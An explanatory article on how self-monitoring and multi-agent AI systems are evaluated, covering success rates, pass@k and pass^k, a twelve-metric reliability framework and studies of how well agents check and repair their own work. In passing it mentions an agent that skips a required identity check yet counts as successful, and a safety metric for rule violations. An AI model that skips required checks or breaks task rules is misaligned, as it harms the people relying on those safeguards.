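# Evaluation metrics for self-monitoring and multi-agent AI systems, and why they are still under development

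## What are these systems, and what would a metric of them have to measure?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, responds to text by writing text. Developers build these models into systems that work through a task step by step, in which the model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. A language model that uses tools in this loop until it ends the task is called an agent. Some systems are self-monitoring, meaning they check their own work before delivering it. Multi-agent systems split the task among several agents with different roles. An evaluation metric is a number that expresses how well such a system works. Evaluators might want metrics for how often the finished work is right, how many of its own mistakes the system catches, whether a second agent improves on the first,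 and which part caused a failure.

Companies already sell systems that run teams of agents. The Chinese company Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi system, and OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also use several agents for programming (Zhang, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*).

### One run, from request to program

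A much smaller team might have three agents, a planner, a coder and a reviewer, that together produce a program. A librarian asks for a program that reads a list of loans and prints what each late borrower owes, at ten cents a day, with children exempt. The planner splits the job into parts (read the file, count the days late, work out the fine) and sends them to the coder, but leaves out the exemption for children. The coder writes the program, tries it on two sample loans, gets sensible amounts and passes it on. The reviewer reads the code and correctly reports that it counts a book returned on its due date as one day late. The coder fixes the line, the reviewer approves, and the run ends, but the program the librarian receives still fines children.

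The program as the coder first completed it is the candidate, because it could have gone to the librarian as it stood. The coder's trial on two loans is a self-check, a test that an agent carries out on its own candidate. The reviewer is a critic: a separate model that inspects another agent's work and reports faults. Around each model sits a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools and decides when it may stop. In this team the harness shows the reviewer the planner's message but not the librarian's request, so the reviewer has no means of noticing that a rule is missing. The pipeline is the whole system under test, meaning the agents, their tools and the order in which work passes between them. The trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls in one run. (Many papers write "scaffold" for harness and "trajectory" or "transcript" for trace.)

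If the harness had forwarded the librarian's request, the same three models might well have delivered a correct program. For this reason, Gu (2026) argues in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* that what people report as a model's score is the score of the model plus its harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* takes the same view of the company's own tests.

### What there is to score

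The simplest score for the librarian's run is zero, because the program is wrong. This score comes from an outcome metric, which is computed from the end result alone. The usual outcome metric is the task success rate, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as the fraction of tasks on which the agent reaches the specified goal. The end result is the state of the world, not the agent's closing message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the reviewer's approval is not part of the outcome in the librarian's case.

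Process metrics come from what happened during the run, and the trace offers a good deal of material for them.

| What an evaluator could score | What the librarian's run would show |
|---|---|
| The final program | Wrong: it fines children |
| Each step | An incomplete plan, then code with one further error of its own |
| Each check | The self-check lets a wrong candidate through; the reviewer flags it |
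| The repair after a check | One correct fault report, one fix |
| The messages | One of the librarian's rules lost between planner and coder |
| The cost | Tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), tool calls, minutes |
| Repeated runs | How many of, say, fifty runs of the same request end well, and how much they differ |

Only the first row is a pure outcome metric, though an evaluator can also collect outcomes from the repeated runs in the last row. An evaluator has to repeat the runs because a model's output varies, so the planner may well relay the rule about children on another attempt.

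The rows can disagree. On this run, the reviewer's error detection rate (the share of wrong candidates that a check flags as wrong) and the repair rate (the share of correctly flagged errors that the system has fixed by the end) are both one out of one, but the librarian still gets a wrong program. The reverse can also happen. If the list had contained no children, the printout would have shown the right amounts and not revealed the planner's omission. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. Gu wants outcome and process metrics side by side, and adds that two agents can both solve a task but differ widely in tokens, retries and failed edits.

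For a team, the evaluator also has to read the trace as a whole. Once the due-date line is right, the coder's part looks faultless, because the coder did what the plan asked. The evaluator can see that the planner dropped the rule only by comparing the librarian's request with the planner's message. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) therefore uses the joint trace of all agents, together with the messages between them, as its unit. Failure attribution, which means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, requires reading the trace this way. Even in this toy case the answer is debatable, because the planner dropped the rule but a harness that hides the request from the reviewer may also be responsible.

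A process metric can also reward the wrong thing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines trajectory efficiency as the length of the shortest successful run divided by the number of actions the agent took. If twelve actions would have been enough and the team took twenty, its efficiency is 0.6. But the shortest successful run will usually contain no checks, because work that is right the first time doesn't need them. Every self-check then lowers the score, and a coder that never tests anything scores higher whenever its code happens to work. The definition also sets efficiency to zero for failed runs, so an average over many runs depends partly on how often the team succeeds, even though it looks like a measure of process.

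### Why the parts do not give the whole

One way to score a system with so many parts is to measure each part separately and calculate the system's score from the results. The simplest calculation is multiplication. If a task takes *N* steps, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, then the whole run is right with probability *p* to the power *N*. For twenty steps at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even at 99% per step, the probability falls below one half at step 69.

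This reasoning has somewhat influenced how people think about long tasks. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* describes a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and derives a success rate that falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Toby Ord has since withdrawn his hypothesis that the failure rate is constant, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The exponential formula assumes that errors are never corrected and that steps succeed or fail independently. A self-monitoring team is likely to violate both assumptions.

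The first assumption no longer holds when a system checks its work. Suppose 5% of steps go wrong, a check after every step catches 80% of those errors, and the system successfully repairs 75% of the errors it catches. It then repairs 60% of all errors, so each step ends up right 98% of the time, and the chance that all twenty steps succeed rises from 36% to about 67%.

That calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose the same check also flags 10% of the steps that were right, and the needless rework ruins one in five of those. Each step then ends up right 96.1% of the time and the run succeeds about 45% of the time, so most of the gain is lost. Even a modest rate of false alarms can ruin many steps, because there are nineteen right steps for every wrong one. A metric that counts only the errors a check catches will miss this loss.

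A system need not catch an error at once, either. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that is still reversible) or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, only about one run in ten has avoided failure after a hundred steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the share rises to about six in ten. The parameters are invented, but they show how much can depend on the recovery rate, which scores for individual steps don't measure. The librarian's program was contaminated from the planner's message onward, but anyone who compared it with the request before delivery could still have found and fixed the error.

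The second assumption, independence, does more damage to the arithmetic. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a two-step example. Let one toss of a fair coin decide both steps. If both succeed on heads, each step succeeds half the time and so does the run. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the run never does. Multiplication gives one quarter in both cases and is wrong in both. For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ the correct figure is

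*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. Separate tests of the two steps say nothing about ρ.

If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole pipeline could succeed anywhere from 0% to 95% of the time. Suppose each step fails in five of a hundred runs. If all the failures fall in the same five runs, the other 95 succeed. If every failure falls in a different run, all hundred runs fail. The general bounds that Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) apply to agent pipelines in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* give the same range, and it cannot be narrowed using the step scores alone. In practice, the success rate could plausibly be higher or lower than the product of the step scores. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which concerns agents that work out value added tax, points out that it is higher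 when errors cluster on the same hard cases and lower when they are scattered or arise in the handoffs between agents.

Clustered errors make a reviewer less useful. When every step in a chain has to succeed, multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates the chain's reliability if errors coincide. But a reviewer helps only when it is right and the coder is wrong. If the coder fails on 10% of tasks and the reviewer would misjudge 10%, a wrong program gets through on 1% of tasks when their errors are independent. If they fail on the same tasks, it gets through on 10%, and the reviewer catches nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that the reviewer is very often the same model as the writer with a different prompt, and so shares its blind spots. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that extra copies of an agent don't help with an error made earlier in the chain. If three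 coders all receive the planner's mistaken message, all three will write programs that fine children, and a vote among them won't catch the error.

Lin and colleagues give a version of the product that always holds, using conditional probabilities. It multiplies the chance that step one succeeds by the chance that step two succeeds given that step one did, and so on to the end. To estimate those chances, however, an evaluator has to run the whole pipeline many times and label every step, and could get the overall success rate from those same runs by counting the successful ones. The estimates help locate where runs go wrong, but they don't remove the need to test the whole pipeline. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is support for their conditional independence.

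### What makes a number trustworthy

All of these scores depend on ground truth, the label that an evaluator takes as correct when computing a metric. For the final program, it might come from a set of tests that the team never saw, including one with a child on the list. It is harder to establish for a single step. Suppose the planner specifies a software package that the harness blocks, and the coder cannot choose another. Lin and colleagues distinguish two conventions for labeling such a step. One labels it by its local goal, so the plan passes because it was sensible. The other labels it by whether the run can still succeed afterwards, so the plan fails. Under the second convention, the run succeeds exactly when every step does, but an evaluator cannot determine a step's label from that step alone. Evaluators assign these labels by hand or use a judge model, a language model that grades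 runs from outside the pipeline (a critic works inside it).

Second, the measurement should be repeatable, giving the same value when someone takes it again under the same conditions. A repeatable measurement can still be wrong, though repeatability is easily mistaken for correctness. If a bathroom scale shows 73 kilograms every morning for a person who weighs 70, repeated weighings on that scale won't reveal the error, but testing it with a known weight will.

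A metric is valid if it measures the quality it is named after. The steady scale is not valid because its number is not the person's weight. An accurate scale would also be invalid if its maker sold it as a fitness meter, because it would measure weight, not fitness. The reviewer can have a similar problem. If it approves nine programs in ten in every batch, its approval rate is repeatable. But publishing that rate as "code quality" implies that better code is approved more often, and a lenient reviewer would produce the same rate from bad code.

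Researchers have proposed metrics for every row of the table above, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes a general shift from scoring outcomes alone towards measuring the process. But few of these metrics have been shown to measure what they are named for. Validating a "self-correction" score, for instance, would mean showing that it goes up when a system gets better at correcting itself, and not when its mistakes become easier to spot or its judge model grades more leniently. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agents and their benchmarks, lists the validity of the measurements as a problem separate from the agents' failures. Pan and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of failure.

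## What does the final success rate hide?

Most evaluations of agents report the task success rate, which is easy to measure because a program can often do the marking. τ-bench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking them) in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. At the end of each conversation, a script checks whether the database is in the correct state. GAIA, another benchmark, asks questions that require browsing the web and reading files, and a script compares the agent's short answer with the correct one. Neither result depends on a judge model. The success rate is also close to what users want. The librarian wants a program that charges the right fines, and has little reason to care how many errors the reviewer caught.

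The success rate is an average, so agents that behave very differently can have the same one. Suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and no others, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task, independently on each attempt. Both have a success rate of 60%. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task four times, A succeeds all four times in 60% of cases and B in only 13% (0.6⁴). A's user can learn which tasks not to give it, but B can fail on any task, so its user would have to check every result.

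### One success in k attempts, or k out of k

Two metrics separate A from B. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds is pass@*k*, which researchers first used for code-writing models. The probability that all *k* attempts succeed is pass^*k*, which came in with τ-bench. To estimate them, an evaluator runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, then for one task

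pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With *k* = 1, both equal the success rate. For agent A, both stay at 60% however large *k* gets. For agent B, pass@4 is 97% and pass^4 is 13%.

Pass@4 is the relevant figure when a test suite can pick the one good program out of four, while pass^4 is more relevant when every run goes straight to a customer. The librarian could ask for four programs, but a high pass@4 is of little use to her if she can't tell which of them treats children correctly.

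Repeated runs are needed because raising the success rate to the power *k* can give the wrong answer. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that this shortcut works for a single task only if the runs are independent, and that they often aren't. Across many tasks, it fails even when the runs are independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. For agent A, the shortcut gives 13% when the right answer is 60%.

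Real agents fall between A and B. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, twenty times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by success rate (58.3%) but second by pass^20 (46.9%). If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so most of its successes must come from tasks it solves almost every time. Kimi-K3 looks more like agent B. It solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Pass@20 would be of little help to a company choosing between the two for unattended work.

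An agent that never succeeds and one that succeeds half the time can both have a pass^*k* near zero, so a low score does not show whether trying again would help. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents three attempts at each of a set of multi-stage analytical tasks. On one class of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so rerunning the agent would not have helped much. On another class, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, which means that it solved each task on all three attempts or on none.

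These estimates need more runs than evaluators usually do. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. The formula gives it a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row will be satisfied. But an agent whose true success rate is 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. The estimator is right on average, but with ten runs of one task it can only give 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and one more success would have moved this agent from 2.2% to 20%. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces this noise, though the score for any one task remains crude. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that related work often reports only pass@1, often from a single run, and rarely states how many runs were used.

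### Twelve metrics of reliability

Even pass^*k* measures only whether the agent succeeds, and only under unchanging conditions. Every run in which an agent skips the identity check but books the right flight counts as a success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, published at ICML) proposes a wider set of twelve metrics, based on four concerns that recurred in a survey of how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat reliability.

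| Group | Metric | What the evaluator compares or counts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs of a task |
| Consistency | Trajectory (distribution) | The mix of action types from run to run |
| Consistency | Trajectory (sequence) | The order of the actions from run to run |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls from run to run |
| Robustness | Fault | Success with and without failing tools |
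| Robustness | Environment | Success before and after changes to data formats and tool names |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success with the original and with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score (three metrics) | The agent's stated confidence and its actual results |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations were, where there were any |

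All twelve run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each task several times, takes the observed success rate *p* for that task, and computes

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Agent A therefore gets 1, while agent B, whose true success rate is 60% on every task, gets 0.04.

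For fault robustness, the evaluator runs the benchmark once normally and once with simulated timeouts, server errors and the like, and computes

fault robustness = success rate with faults ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1.

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Environment and prompt robustness use the same ratio with a different disturbance.

In traditional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. None of the above is reliability in that sense. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim for an AI system likewise needs a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions, and evidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree with the aim but argue that it is too early to apply it to agents, because nobody can yet list the tasks, tools and websites that a general-purpose agent will meet.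 They propose their metrics for use in the meantime.

### What they found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. Where the settings allowed it, the team switched off random sampling, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also had a language model reword each task in five ways, injected faults into tool calls, and changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses.

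Their main finding is that reliability has risen much less than accuracy (their term for the success rate). Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public results page, gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The oldest model tested and one of the newest scored as follows.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 71.1% |
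| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Safety (not part of the overall score) | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The success rate more than quadrupled, while overall reliability rose by 0.15. About nine-tenths of that rise came from predictability, and consistency did not change. The highest overall reliability of any model was 0.87.

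Reliability also depends on the type of task. GPT-5.5 has a reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench but 0.79 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behavior is easier with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web. On both benchmarks, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Rewording the instructions hurt some models considerably, while tool faults and format changes hurt most models very little.

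How large the lag looks depends partly on the scale. Between the two models in the table, the failure rate fell from 83% to 29%, a drop of about two-thirds, while the distance from perfect reliability fell from 0.31 to 0.16, a drop of about half. Reliability still lags on this scale, but by much less than it seems to when a success rate rising from 17% to 71% is compared with a reliability score rising from 0.69 to 0.84. In *New Paper*, an essay on the project, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly, and that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

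They also address the objection that reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. This is true in the limit, because an agent that never fails is always consistent. But they estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and none of the tested models averaged more than 80%. At success rates of 80% or less, it matters a great deal whether failures are confined to a known set of tasks or can happen on any task.

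### Where the metrics mislead

An agent that fails every task on every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metric this way to separate reliability from capability, and an agent that dependably fails is at least easy to rule out. But the effect also appears among agents that people might actually compare. In the GAIA results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, the weakest model, with a success rate of 12.9%, scores 0.84 for outcome consistency. This ties the best score in the table and is well above the 0.60 of GPT-5.5, which solves 62.8% of the questions. The weakest model's high score is partly a result of its low success rate. At 12.9%, outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.55 however the successes are spread, whereas an agent that succeeds half the time can score close to 0.

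The metric therefore depends on accuracy, which complicates one of the paper's findings. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. For outcome consistency, at least part of the reason may be that smaller models more often fail a task on every attempt. Reporting pass^*k* as well would help, because an agent that always fails scores 0 on it.

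Running each task only five times also inflates the score. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but its results over five runs vary by chance and can never split evenly, so its expected score is 0.2. Agent B would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04. The formula is itself a correction. The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint's version gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as three, a flaw several readers noticed. The range of 30% to 75% that *New Paper* gives for outcome consistency comes from the old formula. The corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, for a slightly different set of models.

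Robustness scores have a similar weakness, because they compare an agent only with its own baseline, so a weak agent can score well. If one agent solves 20% of tasks with or without faults, and faults lower another's success rate from 80% to 76%, the first scores 1 and the second 0.95, although the second still solves almost four times as many tasks. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that the model solves 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks and scores 0.98 for robustness. The university's *GPT-5.2* page gives 60.3% and 0.92 for that model. Because 20.5% of 26 tasks is about five, presumably the easiest ones, the ratio for Claude 3 Haiku rests on very few successes. A buyer would learn more from the success rates with and without faults than from their ratio.

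The high scores for fault robustness may also be partly due to the test's design. Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the software that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens on about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a run of twenty calls, the agent has roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing any fault. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they are weaker evidence that most models cope well with technical failures than a 20% fault rate implies.

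A low trajectory consistency score may not be bad. A coding agent asked to check the input to a login form might write the tests first on one run and last on another, and deliver equally good code both times. Someone who has to audit the agent's work may want the same steps in the same order, but someone who only needs the code probably won't care. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving the metric out where variety is harmless or useful, but by default it makes up a ninth of their overall score.

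That overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and advise users to change them or look at the individual metrics. A review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, objects that the paper gives no principled guidance on choosing other weights, and that if some metrics rise and fall together, the average counts the same property twice. The team did fix its list of metrics before running the experiments, so it could not have picked the ones that made progress look slow.

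Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would lose almost nothing in it. They treat safety as a separate requirement that good scores elsewhere can't offset. This choice narrows GPT-5.5's lead over Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench, which is about 0.19 in overall reliability but would be about 0.24 if safety were included as an equal fourth part. Keeping safety separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because the safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that causes the worst possible harm on one task in a hundred, and otherwise breaks no rules, still scores 0.99.

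## How well does a system catch and repair its own errors?

Two agents can reach the same 60% success rate in different ways. One may get 60% of its tasks right at the first attempt, while the other gets only 30% right at first and repairs enough of the rest to reach 60%. The second agent depends on its checks, so it will probably do worse on tasks where it can't test its work well. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to examine each agent's work before the check, what the check found, and what the agent did next.

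### Self-correction before and after tools

In early experiments, models judged their own answers without outside feedback. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, commented on it and revised it, up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. The largest gains came on tasks where quality is a matter of preference, such as dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On mathematical word problems, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The difficulty in mathematics was detecting errors. ChatGPT initially solved about 75% of the problems, but it commented that everything looked good on 94% of its solutions. Even if all its other comments concerned wrong answers, it flagged at most about a quarter of its errors. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics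 rose above 5 points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some reported gains from self-correction had relied on outside help. Earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with this help, but fell to 89.0% after two rounds of revision without it. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one unaided round, mostly because it replaced correct answers with wrong ones. In a task from *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt contained instructions that were missing from the prompt for the first draft. When Huang and colleagues added them to the first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to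 75.1%.

Newer models are better at correcting themselves without tools, at least where an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to verify. Revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 78.6% to 92.7%, changing 14.5% of its answers from wrong to right and only 0.4% from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with sampling several answers and taking the most common one, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation and not from checking.

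An agent with tools can now run its program and read the error message, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on its judgment of its own work. But the agent still chooses what to test and what result to expect. The librarian's coder, for instance, had no reason to test a child's loan because nobody had told it about the exemption. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in engineering simulations, where some agents passed their own checks and then failed the benchmark's tests.

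### How to grade a check

To score a self-check, an evaluator needs to know what the check found and whether the candidate solution was correct at that moment. The final grade doesn't establish the second point, because the agent may have changed its work after the check. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, solve this with a five-step method that grades the candidate as it stood when the agent checked it. They ran each of ten agents three times on every task in TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

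1. Three judge models read the trace of a run, without seeing its official grade, and locate the first candidate. They name the exact tool call that completed it.
2. The judges classify the agent's first round of checking after that point. The round ends when the agent starts to change its work. It can produce a flag (evidence of an error), a pass (evidence that something works and none that anything is wrong) or no usable result, for instance because a command timed out.
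3. Software sets up a fresh copy of the task's environment and replays the recorded commands up to and including the tool call from step 1. This recreates the candidate.
4. The benchmark's official grader marks the recreated candidate right or wrong.
5. The evaluators compare this mark with the result of the agent's check, and with the official grade at the end of the run.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete an unfinished mathematical proof and compile it. It wrote a full first candidate and ran the compiler, which rejected one step. The agent replaced that step, compiled the proof again without errors and stopped. The official grader failed the first candidate and passed the final version, so the run counts as a wrong candidate, a detected error and a successful repair.

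The replay worked for 98% of the candidates that Luo and colleagues submitted. The rest of the method is only as accurate as the judge models' labels. The team uses the marks and labels to compute seven conditional probabilities. In the table, P(A | B) means the share of cases with B that also have A. The averages weight the ten agents equally.

| Rate | Definition | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Checks attempted | P(agent checks \| candidate exists) | 99.5% |
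| Usable results | P(flag or pass \| agent checks) | 99.4% |
| Error detection rate | P(flag \| candidate wrong) | 61.4% |
| Flag reliability | P(candidate wrong \| flag) | 92.7% |
| Correct pass rate | P(pass \| candidate right) | 90.3% |
| Pass reliability | P(candidate right \| pass) | 51.5% |
| Repair rate | P(final result right \| candidate wrong and flagged) | 49.4% |

(In the paper's per-model results, the columns headed CAR and VPC hold the correct pass rate and pass reliability, which its text abbreviates as CPR and VPR.)

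Agents almost always check their work, although the harness in these experiments, Terminus-2, includes no instruction to do so. When a check flags an error, the candidate solution is nearly always wrong. But nearly four in ten wrong candidates pass the checks, and about half of all candidates that pass are wrong.

The repair rate here is stricter than the one in the librarian's example, because Luo and colleagues count a repair only if the whole result is right at the end of the run. By their definition, the librarian's team would score zero out of one instead of one out of one. The average of 49.4% may therefore understate how often agents fix the faults they find, since an agent that fixes one fault but leaves another gets no credit.

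### Two agents, a thousand candidates each

The rates have different denominators, so they are easier to compare as counts. The table below shows what would happen to 1,000 first candidates from the strong agent GPT-5.5 and 1,000 from the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The rounded counts are calculated from the rates that Luo and colleagues report for each agent.

| | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
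| **Right candidates** | **492** | **120** |
| Passed | 451 | 111 |
| Flagged (false alarm) | 38 | 8 |
| No usable result | 3 | 1 |
| **Wrong candidates** | **508** | **880** |
| Flagged (detected error) | 252 | 614 |
| Passed (missed error) | 251 | 263 |
| No usable result | 5 | 3 |
| **Detected errors repaired by the end** | **190** | **145** |

Qwen3.5-9B has the higher error detection rate, at 69.8% (614 of 880) compared with 49.6% (252 of 508), but its pass reliability is much lower, at 29.7% compared with 64.2%. When its checks pass, a user should still expect the work to be wrong about seven times in ten.

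The reversal comes from the base rates, meaning how many candidates are right to begin with. If *a* is the share of candidates that are right, *c* the share of right candidates that pass and *m* the share of wrong candidates that pass, then

pass reliability = *ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

The two agents pass right candidates at almost the same rate (*c* is 92% for GPT-5.5 and 93% for Qwen3.5-9B). Qwen3.5-9B passes a smaller share of its wrong candidates (30% against 49%), but so many of its candidates are wrong that most of the ones it passes are wrong too. With the same *c* and *m*, its pass reliability would be 75% if 49.2% of its candidates were right. GPT-5.5's would be about 20% if only 12% of its candidates were right. Users need pass reliability to decide whether to trust a result, but it depends on the quality of the work as well as the quality of the check. The ratio *c*/*m* leaves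 out the base rate and gives the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is right, which is 1.9 for GPT-5.5 and 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B.

The two agents were checking different mistakes, so Qwen3.5-9B isn't necessarily the better checker. An agent that often writes programs that won't start will detect many errors just by trying to run them. Across all ten agents, the less accurate ones had higher detection rates. The four whose first candidates were right more than 40% of the time had rates between 49% and 58%, while the other six had rates between 63% and 72%.

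An experiment with a fixed checker supports this explanation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions, and measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models more often missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently from the mistake, so the solution looked sound. These checkers judged other models' written solutions and could not run anything, so the effect may be smaller for an agent with a compiler. Still, a checker's detection rate can vary widely with which model made the errors.

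An evaluator also cannot infer from an agent's success rate how well it checks its work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small models to solve mathematics problems and found that they did not become correspondingly better at judging their own solutions. When the models judged another model's solutions, the smallest was 46% accurate after training to solve problems, almost the same as before training, and 62% accurate after training to judge. The largest of the three became more accurate with both kinds of training. Training to judge also improved the models' problem-solving about as much as training to solve did.

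GPT-5.5's detection rate is based on only about 130 wrong candidates, so chance could move it by eight or nine points in either direction, and by more if the three runs of a task tend to fail in the same way. The 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B is probably real, but small differences between agents may be due to chance.

### From the first candidate to the final result

GPT-5.5 ended up with a much better score than its first candidates would have earned. Its accuracy rose from 49.2% to 78.7%. The general relation is

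final accuracy = initial accuracy + (wrong candidates that end right) − (right candidates that end wrong).

The last term is the damage that revision does to correct work, the same loss that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-4's mathematics. The middle term includes the repairs that follow a flag in the first round of checking. Their share of all candidates is

(1 − initial accuracy) × error detection rate × repair rate.

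For GPT-5.5 this is 0.508 × 0.496 × 0.755, or 19.0%. Detection followed by repair accounts for about 19 of the 29 points the agent gained. The same calculation gives different shares for other agents.

| Agent | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Gain (points) | From first-round detection and repair | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 78.7% | 29.4 | 19.0 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 77.5% | 28.3 | 20.9 | 7.4 |
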